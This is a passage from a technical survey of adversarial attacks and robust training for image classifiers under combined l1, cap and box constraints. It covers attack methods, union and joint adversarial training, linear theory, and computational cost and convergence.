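The median cap was 64/255, eight times the median for the normally trained models. On the two l-infinity-trained models, every cap tested reduced l1-APGD's success by more than 5%. This makes sense because l-infinity training prepares a model for small changes to every coordinate. An l1 attack does better by making large changes to a few coordinates, which the cap prevents. SLIDE's result on the ImageNet model doesn't fit this explanation, since a cap of only 4/255 barely reduced its success.

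Training against other norms can have the opposite effect on attacks. Eilers and colleagues trained models on attacks with $p$ drawn at random between 1 and 2. Attacks with $p$ near 1 then had to change almost the whole image to succeed. The first row of the table is consistent with this, because the tightest cap for l1-APGD was on the l1-trained network. However, l1-APGD fooled that network on only 8.65% of images even without a cap, so a modest improvement in the search could change which cap passes the test.

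### Steering the budget towards sensitive pixels

Shirian and Vadaei use a much larger budget, an average of 4/255 per coordinate, with their random caps of about 12/255. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the total is about 2,360, more than a hundred times the ImageNet budget in the other study. The attacker can change a large part of the image and has to decide where to change it most.

Their attack first computes the gradient of the correct class's score on the clean image. It averages the gradient's magnitude over the three colour channels of each pixel, trims extreme values, and scales the result into an importance map $M$ with an average of 1. It then adds a reward to the usual loss:

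$$\frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_i (M_i - 1)\,|\delta_i|.$$

In practice a smooth function replaces $|\delta_i|$. Before scaling by $\lambda/B$, the reward for changing a coordinate with importance 3 is 2 per unit of change, and the penalty for changing one with importance 0.4 is 0.6 per unit. The importance map stays fixed during the attack and affects neither the budget nor the caps. Each of the 50 steps moves every coordinate by the same amount, in the direction given by a running average of gradients. The attack then clips to the caps and the box, and projects onto the l1 ball.

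The tests covered ten adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The baselines were PMA, an attack that maximises the margin between class probabilities, and two versions of APGD with different losses. All the attacks had the same budget and caps. The steered attack beat the best baseline on every model. The smallest gain was 2.52 percentage points (from 30.83% to 33.35%) on a CIFAR-100 transformer, and the largest was 17.70 points (from 37.2% to 54.9%) on an ImageNet convolutional network.

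The baselines spread their changes almost evenly, putting about 11% of the total change into the most important 10% of pixels, while the steered attack put 19% to 30% there. The steered attack used no more of the budget, but its largest changes were bigger, averaging 16.8/255 on CIFAR-10 compared with 10.8/255 to 11.9/255 for the baselines. Its images were also further from the originals by LPIPS, DISTS and a third measure of image similarity.

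To find out which part of the reward helps, Shirian and Vadaei altered the importance map on one model per dataset:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| no reward | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| $M_i$ in place of $M_i - 1$ | 3.9% | 13.7% | 20.4% |
| random map | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| reversed map | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| smoothed map | 17.6% | 34.4% | 36.2% |
| full method | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

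Even a random map helps, so part of the gain comes from spreading the budget unevenly, whichever coordinates get more of it. The real map adds another 5 to 10 points. The version without the subtraction rewards change everywhere and does worse than no reward, possibly because it discourages shrinking a coordinate towards zero, which must happen before its sign can change.

The linear theory explains most of this pattern. The reward partly corrects for the sign step, which suits a joint constraint poorly because it ignores how large each gradient entry is. If this is right, an attack that already selects coordinates by gradient should do better still, and l1-APGD does. Shirian and Vadaei adapted it and the fast minimum-norm attack to the same limits, and acknowledge that l1-APGD remains stronger than their method:

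| Model | Best baseline | Steered attack | Fast minimum-norm | l1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 10.28% | 17.98% | 22.88% | 32.55% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 25.38% | 32.53% | 43.23% | 49.19% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 28.20% | 36.00% | 16.50% | 69.00% |

On the ImageNet model, the steered attack found barely half as many errors as l1-APGD, so its success rates are poor estimates of worst-case robustness. Its gains over the baselines are better evidence about how to improve sign-step attacks. It is an open question whether the reward would also improve l1-APGD.

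The attack's success also depends on the reward's strength, $\lambda$. On CIFAR-10, success peaked at 20.6% with $\lambda = 0.35$ and fell to 14.7% with $\lambda = 1$, even though the attack then put even more of its change into important pixels. Shirian and Vadaei chose $\lambda$ on 100 separate images per dataset, so the reported gains don't come from tuning on the test images. The reward also helped with each of the four losses they tried.

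Replacing the sequence of projections with the exact joint projection barely changed the success rate. It fell from 19.6% to 19.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.9% to 37.7% on CIFAR-100, and rose from 36.8% to 37.2% on ImageNet.

Because the steps are small, about 2/255, and the average coordinate stays far below its cap, little needs clipping, and the two methods probably return nearly the same point most of the time. Together with the clipping experiment, this suggests that enforcing the cap during the search matters far more than projecting exactly, at least for attacks with small, dense steps. Exact projection matters more for l1-APGD, whose steps are larger and sparser.

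A last control removed the caps. On ImageNet, the success rate rose from 36.8% to 40.4%, as expected with more freedom. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 19.6% to 18.3%, another case of a search doing worse in a larger set. Giving every coordinate the same cap of 12/255, instead of a random one, left both success rates unchanged to the last reported digit. This is a little surprising, since changing the projection alone had moved them by 0.2 to 0.4 points. If the result holds up in a repeat, the random variation in the caps contributes little to the method's gains.

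## Training models against jointly constrained perturbations

A defender who expects attackers to obey several limits at once can put the intersection of the balls inside the min-max problem of adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

Here $S$ might be the set of perturbations that satisfy an l1 budget, a cap and the box constraint. Training works as it does for a single ball, except that PGD projects onto the intersection of all three constraints.

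### Gradients from an imperfect attack

The gradient step on the weights holds the perturbation fixed, and Danskin's theorem justifies this when the perturbation exactly maximises the loss. A small move away from a maximiser can't raise the loss to first order, so only the direct effect of the weights contributes to the gradient. The theorem holds for any closed and bounded set, so it applies to an intersection of balls as well as to a single ball.

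PGD finds only an approximate maximiser $\hat\delta$, but for a loss that is convex in the weights, as in linear models, there is still a guarantee. Write $\phi(\theta)$ for the worst loss, suppose the loss at $\hat\delta$ is within $\eta$ of it, and let $g$ be the gradient in the weights at $\hat\delta$. For any other weights $\theta'$,

$$\phi(\theta') \ \ge\ \ell(\theta',\hat\delta)\ \ge\ \ell(\theta,\hat\delta) + \langle g,\theta'-\theta\rangle\ \ge\ \phi(\theta) - \eta + \langle g,\theta'-\theta\rangle.$$

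The first inequality holds because $\phi$ is a maximum, the second because the loss is convex, and the third because the attack is accurate to within $\eta$. Let $\theta'$ be the best possible weights. If $\phi(\theta)$ exceeds $\phi(\theta')$ by more than $\eta$, a small enough step along $-g$ brings the weights closer to $\theta'$.

Close to the optimum, a training step can raise the worst-case loss if the attack finds the wrong perturbation. Suppose the model has one weight $\theta$ and there are two allowed perturbations, with losses $1+\theta$ and $1.01-\theta$. At $\theta=0$ the second has the higher loss, but an attack accurate to within 0.01 may find the first, and training on it lowers $\theta$. A step to $\theta=-0.1$ raises the worst-case loss from 1.01 to 1.11. The losses then differ by 0.21, so the same attack would find the right perturbation at the next step.

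Neural networks lack this protection because their loss is not convex in the weights. The loss at $\hat\delta$ is only a lower bound on the worst loss, and training can reduce the loss at $\hat\delta$ while the worst loss stays high. This is probably why the network trained with the l1 attack SLIDE became robust only to SLIDE. A joint attack that regularly leaves part of the budget unused would create the same risk.

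### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. Let the label $y$ be 1 or $-1$, let the score be $\langle w,x\rangle$, and let the loss be $h(y\langle w,x\rangle)$ for a decreasing function $h$, such as the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-z})$. The product $y\langle w,x\rangle$ is the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. The worst perturbation in $S$ lowers it by the support function $\sigma_S(w)$, so training becomes

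$$\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_i h\big(y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle - \sigma_S(w)\big).$$

*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula for an arbitrary norm, where the penalty is the radius times the dual norm of $w$. A budget and a cap together form the unit ball of a single norm, so the formula applies to them unchanged. Adding the box constraint, which keeps pixels between 0 and 1, makes the penalty vary by example because pixels near either limit have less room to move.

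A small classifier is trained against perturbations with an l1 budget of 1.5 and a cap of 1 on each coordinate. The training set has four examples, which are $(1.4, 0)$ and $(0.9, 0.9)$ with label 1 and their negatives with label $-1$. In terms of the weights' magnitudes, the penalty for the budget alone is 1.5 times the larger weight, the penalty for the cap alone is the sum of the weights, and the penalty for both limits is the larger weight plus half the smaller. The table includes only the two positive examples because the other two are symmetric.

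| Weights | Clean margins | Penalty, budget alone | Penalty, cap alone | Penalty, both | Margins under both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 1.4, 0.9 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.4, −0.1 |
| $(1,1)$ | 1.4, 1.8 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.1, 0.3 |
| $(2,1)$ | 2.8, 2.7 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.3, 0.2 |

The budget penalty depends only on the largest weight, so it favours spreading weight over many features. Using few features is favoured under the cap penalty, which increases with the size of every weight. The joint penalty counts the larger weight in full and the smaller at half. The uneven weights $(2,1)$ classify all four examples correctly under every allowed perturbation.

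No classifier can do this against either single-norm attacker. An attacker constrained only by the budget can move both $(1.4,0)$ and $(-1.4,0)$ to the origin, and a classifier can give the origin only one label. An attacker constrained only by the cap can do the same to $(0.9,0.9)$ and $(-0.9,-0.9)$. A defender who trains against either ball, or against their union, therefore faces an impossible problem, even though the joint problem has a simple solution.

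### Regression under several limits

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) solved a related problem in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, years before adversarial training became popular. They predict a vector of targets $b$ from a matrix $A$ with one row per example and one column per feature. An adversary adds a vector $\delta_j$ to each column $j$, and they choose the weights $w$ to minimise the worst-case value of $\|b-(A+\Delta)w\|_2$, where $\Delta$ is the matrix with columns $\delta_j$.

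Suppose first that each column has its own limit, $\|\delta_j\|_2 \le c_j$. The disturbance changes the residual $b-Aw$ by $-\sum_j w_j\delta_j$, which by the triangle inequality can lengthen it by at most $\sum_j c_j|w_j|$. The adversary achieves this by pointing every $\delta_j$ along the residual, with signs that make the contributions add up. The robust problem is therefore

$$\min_w\ \|b-Aw\|_2 + \sum_j c_j|w_j|.$$

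With equal limits, this is the Lasso, a standard method that sets many weights to zero. (The usual Lasso squares the residual, which gives the same solutions for a different penalty strength.)

Several limits can also tie the columns together. Let $z_j$ be the size of $\delta_j$, and let the adversary satisfy convex conditions $f_k(z)\le 0$. For given sizes, the same argument adds $\sum_j |w_j|z_j$ to the residual, so the adversary only has to choose the best sizes. Xu and colleagues replace that maximisation with its Lagrangian dual, which is exact if the set of allowed sizes has a non-empty relative interior:

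$$\min_{w,\ \lambda\ge0,\ \kappa\ge0}\ \|b-Aw\|_2 + \max_z\Big[\sum_j(|w_j|+\kappa_j)z_j - \sum_k\lambda_k f_k(z)\Big].$$

Each $\lambda_k$ is the multiplier for one limit, and each $\kappa_j$ keeps a size from going negative. The defender minimises over the multipliers and the weights together, and this problem is convex.

The case of a cap $z_j\le c$ and a budget $\sum_j z_j\le B$ is particularly simple. With multiplier $\lambda$ on the budget and $\mu_j$ on each cap, the penalty is $B\lambda + c\sum_j\mu_j$, subject to $|w_j|\le\lambda+\mu_j$. The smallest feasible $\mu_j$ is $\max(|w_j|-\lambda,0)$, and minimising over $\lambda$ then gives $\sigma_S(w)$, the same penalty as for the linear classifier. If $B=kc$, this is also the penalty for an adversary who may corrupt any $k$ features by up to $c$ each.

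These limits apply to a feature's disturbance over the whole dataset, so the adversary can concentrate it on a few examples. Adversarial training usually limits each example separately. With squared error, an attacker who can perturb each example within $S$ can raise that example's loss from $r_i^2$ to $(|r_i|+\sigma_S(w))^2$, where $r_i$ is the clean residual. This increase is larger for examples that the model already fits badly.

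### Solvers for linear adversarial training

The penalty has kinks wherever a weight is zero or two weights tie, which slow ordinary gradient methods. For classification, Ribeiro and colleagues avoid the kinks by replacing the penalty with a variable $t$. They minimise the smooth average of $h(y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\rho t)$, where $\rho$ is a scaling constant, subject to $\rho t$ being at least the penalty. Projected gradient descent solves this problem, and momentum speeds it up. For regression, they solve a sequence of least-squares problems with squared penalties on the weights, adjusting the penalties after each one.

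The largest motivating example is predicting traits of 504 lines of wheat from whole-genome data. The regression solver finished in under five minutes, while a general convex solver had not converged after a day. A model trained against l-infinity attacks with a default radius explained 35% of the variation in the trait. The Lasso explained 38% after cross-validation was used to choose the best penalty strength on held-out data. The uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely, so the default radius did about as well without tuning.

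For classification, Ribeiro and colleagues derive the projection only for l2 and l-infinity attacks. A version for jointly constrained attacks would have to project onto the set of pairs $(w,t)$ with $\rho t\ge\sigma_S(w)$. Moreau's decomposition, a standard identity in convex analysis, reduces this to projecting onto scaled copies of $S$, so the joint projection described earlier and one additional one-dimensional search would be enough.

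### Deep networks trained with a count and a cap

For deep networks, the 2019 experiments in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* trained directly on a joint constraint. Croce and Hein used their projected attack to perturb a limited number of pixels within caps that follow the local variation of the image. They compared this with training against the pixel count alone, an l2 ball and an l-infinity ball. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, with CornerSearch as the attack when there is no cap and PGD when there is one:

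| Trained against | Clean | 10 pixels, no cap | 100 pixels, variable caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 88.4% | 2.2% | 27.6% |
| l-infinity | 79.9% | 10.8% | 50.4% |
| l2 | 80.4% | 13.8% | 53.2% |
| pixel count | 82.3% | 46.0% | 34.6% |
| count and caps | 76.2% | 5.6% | 62.8% |

Training on the joint constraint gave the best accuracy under the joint attack, almost ten points above l2 training. It also had the lowest clean accuracy, and it barely helped when the attacker could change pixels without a cap. This fits the geometry, since robustness on an intersection doesn't imply robustness on the larger sets that intersect. The network trained with a limit on the pixel count did poorly in the last column, but its training didn't cover that attack, because changing 100 pixels exceeds the limit of 10 even if every change is small.

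On handwritten digits, joint training did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 99.3%, compared with 99.2% for the normally trained network. Accuracy under the capped PGD attack was 93.6%, compared with 88.2% after l-infinity training. The lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 may therefore depend on the dataset or the training settings. Each of these tests used 500 images, which gives standard errors of about two points on CIFAR-10. The strongest capped attack was also the one used in training, so a different attack might cause more errors.

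### Training on the union

Most training against several norms uses the union of the balls instead. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the perturbation for each training step:

- MAX runs a separate attack in every ball and trains on the one with the highest loss.
- AVG runs the same attacks and trains on all of them.
- SAT picks one norm at random for each batch.
- MSD, or multi steepest descent, builds a single perturbation. At every step it tries the l1, l2 and l-infinity moves, projects each result onto its own ball, and keeps the one with the highest loss.
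- E-AT, or extreme norms adversarial training, uses only l1 and l-infinity attacks, one per batch.

Maini and colleagues introduced MSD because MAX and AVG were hard to tune. In their search over training settings on handwritten digits, about 40% of the MSD runs kept more than 50% accuracy against the union, while only 10% of the MAX runs kept more than 40%. On CIFAR-10, their best networks' accuracy against the union was 34.9% with MAX, 40.6% with AVG and 47.0% with MSD.

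Croce and Hein introduced E-AT two years later in their work on quick fine-tuning. When fine-tuning an existing model, E-AT chooses the norm for each batch in proportion to the model's recent errors under each norm. If the model errs on 60% of l-infinity attacks and 40% of l1 attacks, E-AT uses l-infinity for 60% of the batches. It omits l2 because, for linear models, the convex hull of the l1 and l-infinity balls already covers the usual l2 ball.

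Croce and Hein tested whether networks behave in the same way by fine-tuning a network with several pairs of radii. They chose the pairs so that the l2 ball inside the hull always had a radius of about 0.6, while the radius of the l2 ball inside the union ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. The resulting networks had similar l2 robustness, as predicted from the hull.

They also trained the same small network, a PreActResNet-18, from scratch with every method. These are its CIFAR-10 accuracies at the usual radii:

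| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| l2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| l1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| AVG | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
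| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

MAX ranked last in the earlier comparison but first in this one. A likely reason is that Croce and Hein trained with a stronger l1 attack, since MAX can pick the worst perturbation only if each separate attack is strong. E-AT is within two points of the best method and takes about as much computation as training on one norm.

Fine-tuning made it practical to train much larger models. In three epochs (passes through the training data), E-AT raised the union accuracy of a large l-infinity-trained network from 8.1% to 51.2%, the best reported on CIFAR-10 at the time. Its l-infinity accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, one epoch raised a vision transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7% and lowered its clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.0%.

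### Learned weights on the norms

MAX gives all the weight to one attack and AVG gives the attacks equal weight. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, learn weights in between. For $K$ norms with losses $F_1,\dots,F_K$, their training method, AMPGD, chooses non-negative weights $p_i$ that add up to 1 and maximise

$$\sum_i p_iF_i - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_i\Big(p_i-\frac1K\Big)^2.$$

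A $\gamma$ near zero reproduces MAX, and a very large $\gamma$ reproduces AVG. For losses of 2, 1 and 0.5, the best weights are $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$ when $\gamma=2$ and about $(0.42, 0.32, 0.27)$ when $\gamma=10$. The weights apply to the losses of separate perturbations, one from each ball, so they don't force any single perturbation to satisfy several limits.

On CIFAR-10, AMPGD reached 48.7% union accuracy against the attacks that Maini and colleagues used, compared with 47.0% for MSD. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 46.2% and 44.1%. AMPGD's gain over MSD was larger on handwritten digits, from 55.9% to 59.3% under AutoAttack.

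Wang and colleagues also prove a convergence result for APGDA, a different algorithm from the same work. APGDA looks for one perturbation that fools several models, or that works on several images, and learns a weight for each model or image. It alternates one projected gradient step on the perturbation with one on the weights. If the losses have Lipschitz gradients, the allowed set is convex and bounded, and the steps are small enough, APGDA approaches a stationary point of the penalised problem at a rate of $O(1/T)$ after $T$ iterations. That point may not be the best attack. The intersection of several norm balls is convex and bounded, so the result would also cover a jointly constrained perturbation. It does not cover AMPGD, which also has to train the network.

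Attacks on several models worked much better with learned weights than with equal weights. On handwritten digits with an l-infinity radius of 0.2, APGDA, which learns the weights, fooled all four models at once on 90.2% of images, compared with 48.2% for equal weights.

### Union training in 2026

Union accuracy on small CIFAR-10 networks has not risen much since 2022. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a PreActResNet-18 on a mixture of l1 and l-infinity attacks and compared optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent gave a union accuracy of 40.4%, the newer Muon optimiser 39.3%, and AdamW, a common choice for other kinds of training, 36.5%. Training on l-infinity attacks alone with stochastic gradient descent gave a union accuracy of 8.1%.

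These figures come from the best point in each run. By the end of training, the first network had fallen to 35.1%, while its clean accuracy had risen by two points. The network trained with Muon lost less and finished at 37.8%. The stopping point therefore mattered more here than the choice between these two optimisers.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, argue that the norms compete for one set of weights, and so use several. They train one network against l1 attacks and another against l-infinity attacks, then find a curve of intermediate networks that connects them:

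$$\theta(t) = (1-t)^2\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\omega + t^2\theta_2, \qquad 0\le t\le1.$$

Training on the union adjusts only $\omega$ and keeps the two ends of the curve fixed. Different parts of the curve do best against different norms. The final model takes four versions of its most sensitive layers from the curve, one for clean images and one for each of the three norms. A small router selects a version for each input.

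An attacker could try to steer an l-infinity perturbation towards the version of the network meant for l1 attacks. Zhang and Wang therefore exclude any network on the curve whose lowest accuracy across the three norms is more than two points below the best. Their method improved union accuracy over the stronger of MSD and an earlier curve-based method by 2.37 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet.

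### Using union training against a joint attacker

Union training also protects against a joint attacker, whose perturbations lie in all the balls. The model's accuracy against this attacker is at least its best accuracy against any single ball. For example, the E-AT network in the table should classify at least 53.0% of images correctly when the attacker has an l1 budget of 12 and a cap of 8/255, although its union accuracy is 42.4%. Adding the l2 limit raises this lower bound to 66.4%. Both figures assume that the single-norm attacks missed few errors.

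By the same reasoning, training on one well-chosen norm can be a better defence against a joint attacker than union training. For the budget and the cap, l1 training gives a guaranteed accuracy of 59.5% and a clean accuracy of 85.9%, and every union method in the table is lower on both. For all three limits together, l2 training gives a guaranteed accuracy of 68.7% and a clean accuracy of 88.9%. AVG comes closest, with 68.4% and 84.6%. Union training gives up some accuracy to defend against perturbations that a joint attacker is not allowed to use, so it makes most sense when the attacker can choose between the norms.

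Training on the intersection could in principle do better than either, as in the example with four points. The table can't show how much better, because the guarantees above are only lower bounds, and Croce and Hein didn't attack these networks under joint limits or train any on the intersection.

### Dual training and the clean-loss constraint

Multipliers can also control how much clean accuracy a defender gives up. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, treats robust training as a constrained problem in which the average loss on clean examples has to stay below a chosen level $\rho$:

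$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le\rho.$$

The method, called DALE, puts a multiplier $\nu\ge0$ on the constraint. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Perturb the examples with gradient steps that include random noise, known as Langevin steps.
2. Take a gradient step on the weights to lower the robust loss plus $\nu$ times the clean loss.
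3. Replace $\nu$ with $\max(0,\ \nu+\beta(\text{clean loss}-\rho))$, where $\beta$ is a step length.

If the clean loss is 0.7, $\rho$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, a multiplier of 1 rises to 1.02, and the next step gives clean examples slightly more weight. Other methods fix this weight in advance, so the defender has to find it by trial and error. $\rho$ is easier to interpret because it is a limit on the clean loss. In tests on CIFAR-10 with two sizes of network, raising $\rho$ lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy.

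Robey's image experiments use a single l-infinity ball, but the inner set can be any $S$ that the attack can handle. The multiplier $\nu$ is part of the defender's problem and has one value for the whole training set at any time, while a multiplier on a norm limit in $S$, such as an l1 budget, is part of the attacker's problem and differs from image to image. Loosening the l1 budget lets the attacker raise the worst loss, while loosening $\rho$ lets the defender lower it.

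A joint version of DALE would use two multipliers. The projection in each attack step would find a multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps one image's perturbation $\delta$ within the budget, and the outer loop would adjust $\nu$, which weights the clean loss, after each batch. Adjusting $\nu$ could not keep $\delta$ within the budget, because the clean loss doesn't depend on $\delta$.

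## Computational cost and convergence

Running the network takes nearly all the time in a typical attack. The joint projection or the multiplier update adds significantly to the total only when it takes many iterations of its own.

### Counting the cost of one attack

An attack with $N$ steps from each of $R$ starting points costs about

$$R\,N\,(C_f + C_b + C_p),$$

where $C_f$ is the cost of a forward pass, which computes the scores, $C_b$ is the cost of a backward pass, which computes the gradient, and $C_p$ covers the projection or multiplier updates. A backward pass to the input alone takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 needs about 0.56 billion multiplications per forward pass, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet about 4.1 billion.

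The exact projection onto a budget, a cap and the box makes about 30 bisection passes over the coordinates, with roughly five operations per coordinate each time. One cycle of Dykstra's algorithm costs about the same, because it contains an l1 projection. The percentages compare each projection with one gradient:

| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 3,072 | 150,528 |
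| One gradient | 1.1 billion operations | 8.2 billion operations |
| Exact joint projection | 0.5 million (0.04%) | 23 million (0.3%) |
| Dykstra, 20 cycles | 9 million (0.8%) | 450 million (5.5%) |
| Dykstra, 700 cycles | 320 million (29%) | 16 billion (190%) |

The exact projection requires negligible computation in both cases. Dykstra's algorithm adds little computation if it needs 20 cycles, but at 700, close to the average in one of Su and colleagues' tests, it would take about twice as long as computing the gradient on ImageNet. These counts understate the time on a graphics processor because each small operation has a fixed overhead, though processing many images together spreads that overhead across them.

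If each projection took as long as in Su and colleagues' slowest test, the 100 projections in an attack would take 47 hours with Dykstra's algorithm and 49 seconds with the specialised method. Multiplier updates take much less computation, since they only require the current value of each norm and a little arithmetic per constraint.

### Measured costs

Shirian and Vadaei counted the passes in their steered attack and its baselines, all with 50 steps and one start:

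| Attack | Backward passes | Forward passes | Time, CIFAR-10 | Time, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 50 | 53 | 2.86 s | 3.29 s |
| PMA | 50 | 102 | 4.08 s | 4.73 s |
| Steered attack | 51 | 103 | 4.06 s | 4.71 s |

The steered attack's 51st backward pass computes the importance map. This extra pass doesn't explain the attack's advantage, because the success rate stayed the same on all three datasets when the pass replaced one of the 50 attack steps. The attack takes about 40% longer than APGD, mainly because it runs 50 additional forward passes to score each new perturbation so that it can return the best one. The next gradient computation also produces these scores, so a better implementation could probably avoid most of the extra passes.

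An attack takes much longer if it has to be repeated in full to find a penalty weight. Zhu and colleagues measured 23 seconds per targeted CIFAR-10 attack for their homotopy method, 100 seconds for SAPF and 143 seconds for StrAttack. On ImageNet the times were 517, 1,590 and 2,243 seconds. They attribute the difference to the binary search over weights, which makes SAPF and StrAttack restart several times.

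### PGD and Frank-Wolfe

Let $F$ be the loss as a function of the perturbation, and suppose that its gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Let $h$ be the difference between the highest allowed loss and the loss at the start. If the allowed set is convex, PGD with a step of $1/L$ times the gradient and an exact projection satisfies

$$F(\delta_{t+1}) \ \ge\ F(\delta_t) + \frac{L}{2}\|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t\|_2^2.$$

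The loss can't rise by more than $h$ in total, so at least one of the first $T$ steps moves the perturbation by no more than $\sqrt{2h/(LT)}$. If a step doesn't move it at all, the attack has reached a stationary point, where no allowed direction raises the loss to first order. The bound falls as $1/\sqrt T$, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps.

This proof needs the exact projection. For the loss $2\delta_1+\delta_2$, with an l1 budget of 2 and a cap of 1 on each coordinate, the best perturbation is $(1,1)$. An attack that adds the full gradient, projects onto the l1 ball and then clips to the cap ends at $(1,0)$, because the next gradient step leads to $(3,1)$, which the two projections return to $(1,0)$, as in the earlier example. The attack ends at $(1, 0.5)$ if it adds half the gradient per step, and at $(1, 0.9)$ if it adds a tenth. The error shrinks with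 the step length, which fits Shirian and Vadaei's finding that exact projection made little difference to an attack with small steps.

Frank-Wolfe has a similar guarantee. Korotkova and Katrutsa quote a rate of $O(1/\sqrt T)$ for smooth losses that need not be concave. To see where it comes from, let $G_t$ be the Frank-Wolfe gap and $D$ the largest Euclidean distance between two allowed perturbations. A step of size $\gamma$ raises the loss by at least $\gamma G_t - \gamma^2LD^2/2$. Adding up $T$ steps and choosing the best fixed $\gamma$ gives

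$$\min_{t<T} G_t \ \le\ D\sqrt{\frac{2Lh}{T}}$$

once $T$ is large enough for this $\gamma$ to be at most 1.

A cap makes this bound tighter. With an l1 budget of 12 and the box, $D$ can be as large as 4.9 on CIFAR-10. Adding a cap of 8/255 lowers it to 1.23, so the bound on the gap falls to the same value after about a sixteenth as many steps. Part of this reduction is only a change of scale, since the gap at a given point is also smaller in a smaller set.

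Attacks used in practice violate the assumptions of both theorems. A ReLU network's loss has kinks, so no finite $L$ is valid everywhere, and most versions of PGD take steps of a preset length instead of multiplying the gradient by $1/L$.

### Dykstra's algorithm and ADMM

Dykstra's algorithm converges to the exact projection onto the intersection of any closed convex sets that share a point. If all the sets have flat faces, as l1 balls, l-infinity balls and the box do, the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per cycle, though it can take a long time to reach that stage.

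Suppose the algorithm projects $(100,1)$ onto the intersection of an l1 ball of radius 2 and a cap of 1 on each coordinate, visiting the l1 ball first. The exact answer is $(1,1)$, but the first 98 cycles all end at $(1,0)$. During these cycles, the first coordinate of the correction for the l1 ball falls by 1 per cycle, and the point starts to move only when that coordinate is small enough. A program that stops when two successive cycles give the same point would therefore return the wrong answer after the second cycle. It should also check that the corrections have stopped changing.

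For convex problems with two groups of variables and a solution that has finite multipliers, ADMM converges for every positive $\rho$, the constant that penalises disagreement between the copies. This result covers its use for computing projections. StrAttack also has two groups, since its three auxiliary copies don't interact directly, but its loss is not convex. For nonconvex losses, convergence theorems cover only some ways of splitting the problem. They usually require a smooth loss and a large $\rho$, and they guarantee at most a stationary point.

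### Augmented Lagrangian methods

The classical convergence theorem for augmented Lagrangian methods is local. If the attack starts near a solution that satisfies standard second-order conditions, the penalty parameter $\rho$ is large enough, and each round nearly solves its inner problem, then the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round.

In the earlier example of a single pixel with loss $\delta^2$ and limit $|\delta|\le0.5$, convergence needs $\rho>4$, even though the penalty curves more steeply than the loss once $\rho$ exceeds 2. Near the solution, the multiplier's error changes by a factor of $-2/(\rho-2)$ each round. With $\rho=10$, the error shrinks to a quarter of its size each round. With $\rho=3$ and a starting multiplier of zero, the multiplier alternates between 0 and 1.5, and the perturbation jumps between 1 and 0.

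The method can settle at a point that violates the constraints when it is far from a solution and no small change reduces the violation. The classical convergence theorem doesn't cover ALMA because ALMA doesn't solve the inner problem between multiplier updates.

### Condat-Vũ splitting and the homotopy attack

Dai and colleagues state the Condat-Vũ theorem for a concave loss whose gradient has Lipschitz constant $L$. With exact gradients, the perturbation and the second variable $v$ converge to a solution if the step lengths satisfy

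$$\frac1\alpha-\beta>\frac L2.$$

The default values, $\alpha=1.6/255$ and $\beta=160$, make the left-hand side of the theorem's condition $-0.625$, so the condition fails for every $L$. The method also uses the base attack's direction in place of the exact gradient. A proposed explanation for why it still works is that, without the loss and the projections, the two updates shrink the variables towards zero as long as $\alpha\beta<4/3$, which the default values satisfy. Choosing $\alpha<1/L$ and $\alpha\beta\le1/2$ satisfies the theorem.

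The homotopy attack's inner solver converges to a critical point even for non-concave losses, provided that the penalty $\lambda$ on the number of changed entries is fixed, the loss is smooth, and some mild further conditions hold. A critical point here is the counterpart of a stationary point for functions with jumps. The theorem does not cover the gradual lowering of $\lambda$ or the safeguard that limits new entries. The safeguard modifies the perturbation after every inner step, so the complete attack is a heuristic even though its inner solver converges on its own.

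### The methods compared

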